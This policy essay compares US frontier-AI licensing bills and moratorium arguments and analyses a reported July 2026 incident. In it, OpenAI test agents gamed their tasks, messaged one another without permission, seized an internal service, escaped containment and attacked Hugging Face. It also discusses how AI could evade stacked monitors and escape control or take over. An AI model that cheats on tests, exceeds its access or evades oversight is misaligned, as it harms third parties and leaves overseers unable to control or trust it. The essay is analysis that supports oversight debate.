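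The three main proposals before Congress in December 2026 would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Stage | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft of 2 December 2026 |
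| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | An evaluation, but no approval | Government approval | Government testing against government standards |
| How officials can stop a model | By an order against a dangerous model | By refusing approval | By blocking its release, or by an emergency order |

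The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that, under the July version, the largest developers would each hire a licensed evaluator, which would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. Renewing a suspension would require a new finding. Developers could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The suspension power is closer to an aviation regulator's power to ground a plane than to its power to refuse a certificate.

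Under the July version, evaluators would judge whether a developer had done enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the worked example, a model with an irreducible risk, *f*, of 1 percent would pass and one with 6 percent would fail. A model with an *f* of 4 percent would also pass, because the benefit of 100 outweighs the expected harm of 80, although the activity as a whole loses 10 after the 30 spent on care. If the developer has already spent the 30, releasing the model may still be the better choice. The test does not depend on whether anyone calls the remaining risk inherent, but someone has to estimate *f* and decide how to count benefits and risks that fall on different groups.

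The July version also treated the regulation of models and uses differently. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, federal rules would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, while states would generally have kept authority over deployment and use. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws on models in place too. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill with her, has not formally joined the new version.

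Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Amodei's aircraft certificate. Hashim and colleagues describe the act as a full licensing regime that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff introduced it a day after the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their draft, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, which matters if the hazard can do damage inside the lab. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, could also make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. The draft could therefore halt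 one kind of work within a licensing system. But apart from the emergency powers, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The bill's sponsors mostly use the operational label. Maloy said companies should be able to show that "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, and Jacobs said that Americans' safety should not depend "on a company's promise", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Asking companies to do this homework makes sense only if it can help. Yet the sponsors used this argument to support closer supervision than either rival bill provides.

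In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies asked for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards. The SAFE AI Act would meet that demand, unlike the FRONTIER Act. That same month, OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer that accepts outside checks may still prefer the version with the fewest rules.

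### Would licensing entrench incumbents?

Sacks accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, and that charge is most specific when it concerns licensing, because getting approval costs money. If an evaluation costs $20 million, it adds 0.2 percent to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion on AI development, but 2 percent to those of a rival that spends $1 billion. An established company also has lawyers and experienced staff to deal with the regulator.

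By contrast, if every model has to wait 90 days for approval, the leader and its closest rival are delayed equally and the gap between them doesn't change. Companies outside the system gain, such as foreign developers that don't sell in the United States. Approval delays therefore support Sacks's argument about China more than his argument about incumbents, unless officials let well-connected firms go first.

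Kahn answers Sacks by pointing to San Francisco's restaurants, which follow more rules than AI companies do at the federal level and still number more than 3,000. But restaurants are cheap to open, so large airliners are a better comparison. Boeing and Airbus make most of them. Certification adds to the cost of entering that market, but designing and building an airliner would cost billions even without it. Training a frontier model is also extremely expensive, and Amodei expects the cost of computing power to concentrate the industry. Licensing would probably add to an existing barrier to entry.

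Lawmakers can exempt smaller firms, and Amodei says many of the rules Anthropic supports already do. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make a developer hire a continuing evaluator only if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over three years. A newcomer could stay below those figures for a long time. But such exemptions are hard to justify on safety grounds under either label. If the danger comes from a model's abilities, a small company's model is no safer than a large company's. If it comes from careless work, a new company with few safety staff may need more supervision. The July version partly addressed this problem by letting the Secretary suspend the model of any developer that had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, regardless of the developer's revenue.

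Open-weight developers have a better case that licensing would hurt them. Examiners would have good reason to demand more evidence before approving open weights, because they could not correct a mistake by ordering the company to withdraw the model. Amodei favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. Even a fair examiner might refuse open-weight models more often, though, which would help companies that keep their models closed.

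### A standard nobody can meet

A licence that no applicant can obtain works like a ban, even if its supporters don't call it one. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of high-level waste. The United States still has no permanent site for such waste. Opponents of AI licensing fear a similar condition, such as a requirement to prove that a model is safe.

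No one can currently provide that kind of proof. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of licensed private evaluators, says that adequate tests "don't exist yet" and that nobody can tell when testers have done enough to call a system safe. The piece treats this as a reason to pay for better measurement. But if Congress required approval first, applicants would have to wait while researchers developed the tests.

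In the worked example, a developer would need 85 independent runs without an accident to be 95 percent confident that *f* was below the break-even point of 3.5 percent. If an accident does harm of 10,000, the break-even point falls to 0.7 percent and the developer would need 427 runs. For a risk of one in a million, it would need about three million. Even that many runs would be weak evidence if the model behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

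Regulators hold aircraft makers to a far stricter target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer flies a new design for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts, whose behaviour they understand, and then test the assumptions. AI developers have no comparable way to predict a model's behaviour from its parts, so an examiner has to rely much more on testing the finished system. This seriously weakens Amodei's comparison with aircraft.

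A law does not have to demand proof, however. When evidence is poor, the result depends heavily on who has to prove what. In October, for example, METR's reviewers thought that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but that the company had not ruled out misalignment. If the law had required developers to rule it out, officials would have refused the models a licence. Under Anthropic's draft bill, which required the government to show an imminent risk in court, officials would have had to allow the models on the same findings. Officials might therefore be unable to stop a dangerous model they did not understand, which is the opposite problem from the one an impossible standard creates.

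Governments do not always enforce a standard that companies cannot meet. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses when the technical standards were late, and companies could keep selling in the meantime. An American regulator under the same pressure might lower its requirements or grant exemptions. Regulation would then be weaker than the law appeared to require, and it would not amount to a ban.

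An unobtainable licence can still be the right outcome, as it would be in the worked example if *f* were 6 percent and nobody could reduce it. It also has an advantage over a prohibition, because a developer who found a way to make the system safe could apply without asking Congress to repeal anything. But legislators ought to know which of the two they are voting for. The superintelligence ban bill is explicitly a ban. The SAFE AI Act would leave the safety standards to officials, so Congress could pass it without knowing whether any company could meet them.

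## The argument from inherent risk to a moratorium

Some people think that no developer of advanced AI could meet the conditions for a licence, and they would rather ask for a halt directly. Their argument has five premises:

1. Above some level of capability, AI systems carry a risk that no available safeguard makes acceptable.
2. This is true whoever builds them.
3. The harm would be irreversible and would fall on people who never agreed to it.
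4. The benefits do not justify such a risk.
5. A halt is feasible and would not raise the risk.

The conclusion is that development above that level should halt. The argument needs all five premises. For example, if a careful company could build such systems safely, a licence would be enough. If a halt made a catastrophe more likely, the size of the danger would count against halting.

### Whether any safeguard is enough

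Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known defence of the first premise in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Pachocki, they say that developers grow AI systems without fully understanding the result. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that Yudkowsky and Soares consider AI development closer to alchemy than to science.

Training rewards good behaviour, but it doesn't determine what a system will come to want. The book compares this with human appetite. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness, and they later invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that only looked like helpfulness during training. Almost any goal would give it a reason to keep running and to gather resources. Swoboda and colleagues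 make a similar argument and add that a superintelligence could probably anticipate human attempts to correct it.

Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers can safely do so only with systems too weak to overpower them. The researchers' methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

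Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thought it very hard to predict a model's behaviour from first principles, and wrote that real models had proved psychologically complex, not fixed on one narrow goal. MIRI replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because power is as useful to a system with a hundred goals as to a system with one. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, sided with MIRI.

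MIRI's reply addresses the point about narrow goals but not the harder part of the objection. A programming agent might work out that seizing a data centre would help it finish a task and still just write the code, because training shaped it to work that way. The two sides disagree about whether training will keep producing such agents as they become more capable. Today's models are only indirect evidence, since the argument is about systems that nobody has built.

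Critics of the book complain about this gap. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the authors state a thesis about current techniques and then argue abstractly about any intelligence greater than ours. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* finds only thought experiments where such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. (Reason also has the authors believing that superintelligent machines will "inevitably" kill everyone, which leaves out their condition about current techniques.)

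The first premise doesn't require certainty, however. Mowshowitz's *Book Review* would add "probably" to the book's prediction and otherwise agrees with it. TheWrap reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, while judging the risk from present models low. Someone who accepts that figure can reject the book's prediction and still find the risk unacceptable. Amodei's January essay itself accepts a milder version of the premise, that a combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is plausible and "a recipe for existential danger".

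Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of demanding definitive proof that AI research will destroy the world, and argues that developers should instead have to show that it won't. Stewart also sees a conflict between predicting superhuman systems within a few years and relying on trial and error to make them safe. His second objection is stronger, because trial and error can work only if there is time for enough trials.

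Defenders of step-by-step safety work don't claim that any safeguard is perfect. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous action in ten, and a separate monitor misses one in five of those that get through. Together they miss 2 percent, and a third layer would lower the figure again. Jan Leike, who then ran safety work at OpenAI, said that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough", according to Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. But the multiplication assumes that actions that get past the filter are no more likely than others to get past the monitor. A system that understood both would look for actions that got past both, and the two together could then miss close to 10 percent.

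### Yampolskiy's broader claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the problem goes beyond current techniques. In "On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence" (Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility, 2022), he argues that people cannot fully explain or predict what an advanced system will do, and that no one has proved that people can control it.

In one of the paper's examples, the passenger in a self-driving car decides less as the car's judgement improves. When the passenger tells it to stop, a car that obeys literally stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A car with more judgement waits for a safe place, and one that understands the passenger even better may guess the reason and drive on to a rest stop. At the extreme, the car stops at a gym without being told to because it thinks the passenger needs exercise.

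The example shows that nobody can have complete control over a system and also get the full benefit of its judgement. But safety may require much less than complete control. Patients cannot predict a surgeon's every decision, yet they are usually safer leaving those decisions to the surgeon. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt replies in the Scientific American article that a superintelligence would exploit any gap in its safeguards, however small, so a safeguard that will only probably work is useless.

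Yampolskiy is less absolute than that. He told Hunt that efforts to solve the problem might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 percent to perhaps 2 percent. If so, the danger is overwhelming, but research still reduces it slightly. The estimate is his personal judgement, and the controllability paper provides no basis for choosing 1 percent over 30 percent.

### Defences outside the model

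So far both sides have looked for safety mainly in the AI system. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive at the pace of human and organisational change. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from an AI cyberattack, whether or not the AI behind the attack is aligned.

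The three researchers also say that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, so the critics concentrate on slowing capabilities and overlook other protections. The researchers doubt that progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This result is compatible with METR's finding of rapid acceleration at Anthropic, because that finding concerned well-specified tasks. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly.

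Their argument works better for some harms than for others. Clinical trials slow a drug company because it obeys the law. An AI system that ignored the law would not wait for a trial, so many of the obstacles that delay AI's benefits would do little to delay an attack. Resilience would still help against attacks that people can notice and survive, but much less against a system that could defeat every human response at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

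Even people who accept the first premise struggle to say at what level of capability it begins to apply. Reason objected to the superintelligence ban, arguing that models already in use have traits it would forbid. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) treats the uncertainty as a reason to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he imagines a driver travelling at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He likens Amodei's plan to slowing to about 50, and says the driver ought to stop. The comparison is persuasive if the edge could be anywhere, but the same reasoning would have justified stopping at GPT-4 in 2023, and it assumes that stopping is safe.

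### Whether it matters who builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their prediction to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", as Lawfare quotes them. They argue that all developers use similar methods and none understands the result, so a conscientious developer has no better tools than a reckless one. Amodei's January essay gives this some support. He wrote that good AI systems might fail to hold bad ones in check because the whole industry uses many of the same training and alignment techniques, which may therefore fail everywhere at once.

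By November, Amodei was stressing the differences between developers. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "The Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it instead of arguing for it. The part about looking inside is especially open to challenge because, as Olson (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Amodei himself acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

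The premise could be true even if the builder's choices matter a great deal. Suppose a careless developer's system had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's had a 5 percent chance. The careful developer would have removed three-quarters of the risk, but hardly anyone would accept the remaining 5 percent. To refute the premise, Amodei needs to show that the best developer's risk is small, not just smaller than a rival's.

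### Consent and benefits

Few people dispute that extinction would be irreversible or that most of humanity has not agreed to risk it. Dilip Sarangan, an analyst at the research firm Frost & Sullivan, asked, "When did society become a testing environment?" Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, who learn the risks beforehand and can leave, nobody could leave a trial of superintelligence.

A halt would also affect people who never agreed to it. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Someone who dies because a halt delayed a treatment has also suffered irreversible harm. Governments also let people impose some risk on strangers, as drivers do. The lack of consent is therefore a strong reason to demand a very low risk, but it is not enough by itself to justify a halt.

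A rough calculation shows how the two losses compare. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths, or 0.125 percent of everyone alive. If only deaths among people now living count, a one-year halt is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. On Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, removing a tenth of the danger would justify a halt of at least eight years.

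These figures favour a pause far more than a permanent ban. A thirty-year halt would result in 300 million deaths, and it would need to lower the chance of extinction by 3.75 percentage points to offset them. The calculation leaves out AI's other benefits, which would weaken the case for a halt, and the loss of future generations, which would greatly strengthen it. It also assumes that a halt would lower the risk.

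Kapoor and colleagues' view of medical research gives reason to think that delay would do less harm than Amodei fears, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. They agree that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, are the bottleneck for new treatments, and they ask how institutions could speed up testing. If they are right, a smarter model won't cure many people until trials improve, and people could work on that during a halt. Existing models would also remain useful. But Kapoor and colleagues would presumably not support a halt, because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available and want society to prepare for them.

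### Whether a halt would work

In January, Amodei wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that it almost emerged by itself from enough data and computing power. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop because nobody could enforce an agreement.

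In September Amodei proposed slowing down. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Both are reasons to want a slowdown, but neither makes one easier to enforce, and he still described verification as a serious challenge. In November, though, he repeated that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable".

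His position can be consistent, since a country that is ahead can slow down a little and keep its lead, but would lose it in a long halt. Still, within eight months he went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to recommending that governments arrange one, which suggests that judgements about whether a slowdown is tenable depend partly on how hard anyone has tried to arrange it. In November he also welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic has offered little so far. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström now thinks that the driver in the fog has slowed only slightly, to 85.

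The most common objection is that China would not stop. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, called the Sanders and Casar bill a "profound mistake". In a statement quoted by TheWrap, it argued that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". It said that letting China take a decisive lead would damage American competitiveness and security without removing the underlying risks. Anthropic has likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and that they hold a substantial lead in computing power.

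The second premise greatly weakens this objection. If nobody can control a superintelligence, neither China nor the United States would gain a lasting advantage by building one first. The race is worth winning only if the winner can control what it has built, which is the point in dispute. ITIF could still reply that AI somewhat below the dangerous level would bring military and economic power, which a country would give up by halting too early.

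Supporters of a halt disagree about how much they need China's cooperation. *America First*, an essay published on Substack, contends that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could slow down alone. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, is less hopeful. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead would last. The project would have the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

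This plan answers ITIF better than a permanent ban does, because it includes a decision about what to do if China refuses. Its drawback is that the United States would give up some of its lead before knowing whether China would agree. In a Chinese analysis of Anthropic's approach to safety, Fudan University likewise describes a workable pause as one in which leading labs in several countries stop together and can verify one another's compliance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, questions whether Chinese leadership in AI would threaten other countries at all, because being authoritarian at home does not make a government aggressive abroad. Even if that is true, a peaceful country could still build a system it could not control.

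The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals gives some reason to think a moratorium could work, since governments agreed to it even though industry used the chemicals widely. But manufacturers had substitutes, and no army depended on the result. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Large AI training runs need far more equipment than a germ laboratory, which makes them easier to detect, though a developer might hide one by spreading it over many sites.

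A halt could also backfire even if every country obeyed it. In "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that safety research depends on feedback from the most advanced models, so a pause would slow it, and that progress might jump when the pause ended. Suppose a halt stopped large training runs for three years while the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year. The first developer to resume could train with eight times the computing power used before the halt, and researchers would have had no intermediate models to practise on.

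A treaty could reduce that jump by limiting chips as well as training and by raising the limit gradually afterwards. Belrose's point about research is also weaker than it was in 2023. Amodei compares aligning that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers would have plenty to study during a halt, but when it ended they would still not know whether their results applied to more capable systems.

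### How long a halt should last

The first premise covers only *available* safeguards, and safeguards can improve. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger to present techniques and understanding, so their argument supports a moratorium that lasts until both have changed. To support a permanent ban, it would also have to show that no future method would work. Yampolskiy's argument comes closer to showing this, because it concerns the relation between people and anything much more intelligent than they are.

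Campaigners' demands do not always match their arguments. Hunt wrote that there is no solution to the control problem, then called for a pause in frontier development while the world debates safety. If no solution exists, the debate could not find one, and the argument would justify a permanent pause. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence with no end date, but their summary of the bill does not argue that every future method would fail too.

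Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, opposed the bill for a related reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but he rejects a permanent ban by one country. This is roughly the position one would expect from someone who considers the danger unsolved.

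Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book from within the field of AI safety, argues that mildly different stories of an AI takeover imply substantially different research and policy. The length of the halt is one example, since Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expects to need many years. Anyone who attributes the danger to present methods also needs a halt that lets researchers develop new ones. But MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research that moves the field towards superintelligence, and inspectors might struggle to distinguish such research from work on making superintelligence safe.

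### A halt without inherent risk

Someone can want a halt while believing that careful developers could build superintelligence safely. On this view, the companies are too hurried or careless to do so now, and development should stop until somebody outside them can make them careful quickly enough. Aviation regulators reasoned similarly about the Boeing 737 MAX, which the United States grounded for 20 months after the second crash. They wanted Boeing to repair the aircraft before it carried more passengers, but they did not think that flying was uncontrollable.

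People who have worked at the companies provide some of the evidence. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, Coxon wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they did not trust anyone else to act responsibly. Hubinger, defending Anthropic's efforts, conceded that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Maribel Lopez, a technology analyst, told TheWrap that companies afraid of being left behind drop safeguards first.

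These statements do not all support the same conclusion. Lopez describes carelessness, while Coxon describes careful people at Anthropic who feel unable to slow down. Hubinger's admission fits either view of the risk, because a company with no plan might be neglecting a problem it could solve or facing one that nobody can solve. The argument from carelessness needs evidence that companies could follow better practices and are not doing so.

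If critics say that governments should inspect careless companies rather than close them down, a supporter of a halt can answer that inspectors may arrive too late. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made this point about Amodei's earlier plan to begin with transparency laws and write stricter ones once those laws had produced evidence. Amodei thought that powerful AI might be only a year or two away, and the article called his gradual approach "dangerously naive" on that timetable. A halt would give legislatures time to catch up. This argument for a halt would be much weaker if a regulator already had staff, powers and adequate tests.

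The replies to a proposed halt therefore have different force depending on the reason for it.

| Reply to a proposed halt | If the risk is inherent | If companies are careless |
|---|---|---|
| The right choices can make the risk very small | Contradicts the first premise, if someone can show that it is true | Does not help unless companies are making those choices |
| The predictions of doom rest on thought experiments | Weakens the case | Misses the point, since the case rests on how companies behave |
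| This company now has strong safeguards and outside evaluators | Does not help if no available safeguard is enough | Answers the case for that company |
| Inspection or licensing would be enough | Does not help, because no applicant could pass | Answers the case if the regulator is ready in time |
| China would carry on | Shows that a halt by one country may fail | Suggests that a halt by one country could make things worse |
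| Progress would jump when the halt ended | Matters unless the halt lasts or methods change | Matters unless the new rules also control the restart |

The objection that China would ignore an American halt weakens the argument from carelessness more than the argument from inherent risk. If any superintelligence would be uncontrollable, such a halt might only postpone the disaster or change which country caused it. But if careful builders can succeed, a halt might let a foreign company with worse safeguards overtake an American one with mediocre safeguards, which would increase the risk. Someone who wants a halt because companies are careless therefore has a particularly strong reason to insist that other countries join it.

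Arguing for a halt on the grounds that developers are careless also gives them more say over when it ends. They could hire evaluators, fix their procedures and ask to restart, and a campaigner who had complained only of carelessness would have to agree once the fixes were good enough. A campaigner who had called the risk inherent could still refuse, even while accepting that every fix was genuine.

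## How each side described the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who think AI companies are careless and people who think nobody can control the technology both cited the breach as evidence. Some critics also argued that blaming the model protects the developer, a complaint that the common account of the labels does not predict.

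### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, the company said it expected such incidents to "become more commonplace" as models with strong hacking abilities spread. OpenAI leans towards the inherent label here, because it treats the breach as an early case of a general trend. Readers also learn from the statement how powerful the models are. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins calls the disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

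On 26 August, OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It called its agents' attempts to cheat on the test "a primary driver" of the breach and their persistence on tasks that seemed impossible "another key driver". The agents also communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. Not all of OpenAI's internal tests had the safeguards that it gives customers' models, which the company called "another factor", and it said weaknesses in its response to early warnings "also contributed". OpenAI admits fault for both failings, but its wording puts the models' behaviour first.

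Much of this explanation is operational. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI can remove such tasks from its tests but can't stop customers from asking for things that turn out to be impossible, so it is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

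OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking would prevent the test from measuring how well a model can hack. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which could have recorded what the agents were doing without limiting them. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had already improved that system using lessons from the breach, so this may overstate how well its monitoring would have worked at the time.

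OpenAI also built a new test after the breach and found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack surrounding systems. This large improvement still leaves some risk. Suppose one run in ten led to an attack without these protections (an invented figure) and one in a thousand did with them. A company that carried out a million protected runs would still have to catch about a thousand attacks some other way.

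The company's other fixes include stricter isolation, wider monitoring and clearer rules about who can stop a run. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. It wrote, "This incident should never have occurred," which implies it could have prevented the breach.

Elsewhere, OpenAI conceded a general alignment problem. It called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". In a longer technical report, OpenAI said that reward hacking, the technical name for this kind of cheating, is present "in all current frontier LLMs". Training had rewarded some cheating, which made it more common, and the company measured the increase only after the breach. It added that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that agents can solve every problem in the intended way.

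The company wrote that agents can do such things "without proper safeguards", which means the tendency is widespread but developers can still prevent the harm. It did not call the hazard inherent in its training method.

### Whether the problem is "mostly prosaic"

OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring than its blog post. It describes "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents combined. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI is wrong to think its problem is "mostly prosaic". Mowshowitz also complains that the report includes almost none of the models' or OpenAI employees' reasoning, so readers cannot judge how deep the problem goes.

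This objection has some support inside OpenAI. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, quotes an anonymous employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee said that OpenAI tries to patch each escape route but cannot patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do". July's exact combination of events may well have been rare, but that is little comfort if other combinations keep producing escapes. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise took the breach as a sign that aligning AI with human intentions "remains an open scientific problem".

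Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former contractor at OpenAI, gave Booth a more operational explanation. Khlaaf pointed out that OpenAI's test environment was not truly sealed off, and that such environments are "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants, whose systems Khlaaf used to audit, often have no physical connection to the internet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network agreed that labs needed stronger containment, but warned that "even best practices" might not be enough.

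The breach cannot show whether Wildeford is right, because OpenAI was not following best practice. Monitoring was switched off, so the failure is little evidence of how much risk would remain under best practice. It does show that the models would attack a third party's systems if nothing stopped them.

### Sanders and Casar's case for a ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar cited the breach and similar incidents when they announced their bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders said there was a frightening new story "nearly every day" about companies losing control of their technology, Common Dreams reported. Casar called the OpenAI breach an "unprecedented moment in the history of technology" and said that some models were now "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled".

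Earlier, however, Representative Casar had described the breach in operational terms. In a letter to Sam Altman, his office asked about "any potential negligence on the part of OpenAI" and called for an investigation into the company's "culpability". Casar later said that executives had left most of his questions unanswered, which may help explain why he moved to a harsher remedy. These unanswered questions were a reason to trust the companies less, but they were not evidence that the models were uncontrollable.

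The breach gives the sponsors better support for a pause than for a permanent ban. It suggests that a leading lab took too little care with a dangerous model, but not that the best safeguards would fail.

Other politicians spoke of "rogue" AI and wanted much milder measures. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The act would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for using agents safely. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained of OpenAI's agents "going rogue" and asked for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing".

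### The objection to "rogue" and "misaligned"

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that it is a mistake to call the model "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned", because these words present it as the wrongdoer and so draw attention away from the people who ran it.

They write that a model has no intent or knowledge of its own and that its outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". An agent may take many steps without asking for approval, they argue, but OpenAI chose its goals and set its limits. They see no evidence that the company could not have controlled these agents. They therefore prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which companies can be held accountable.

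They then go through what OpenAI's staff knew and did over 64 days, relying mainly on the company's own disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team had seen an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test in which agents were using a message board | Advised that there was no need to stop the test |
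| 5–7 July | A further alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service | Made partial repairs, then resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | Nobody had yet noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Let the tests run on |
| 19–29 July | Another alert, and then evidence that OpenAI's own models were responsible | Began containment, shut the research models down by 23 July, and found a last active version on 29 July |

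They say that, based on this record, the breach was foreseeable. OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of the work, and it resumed the tests two days after finding a serious compromise.

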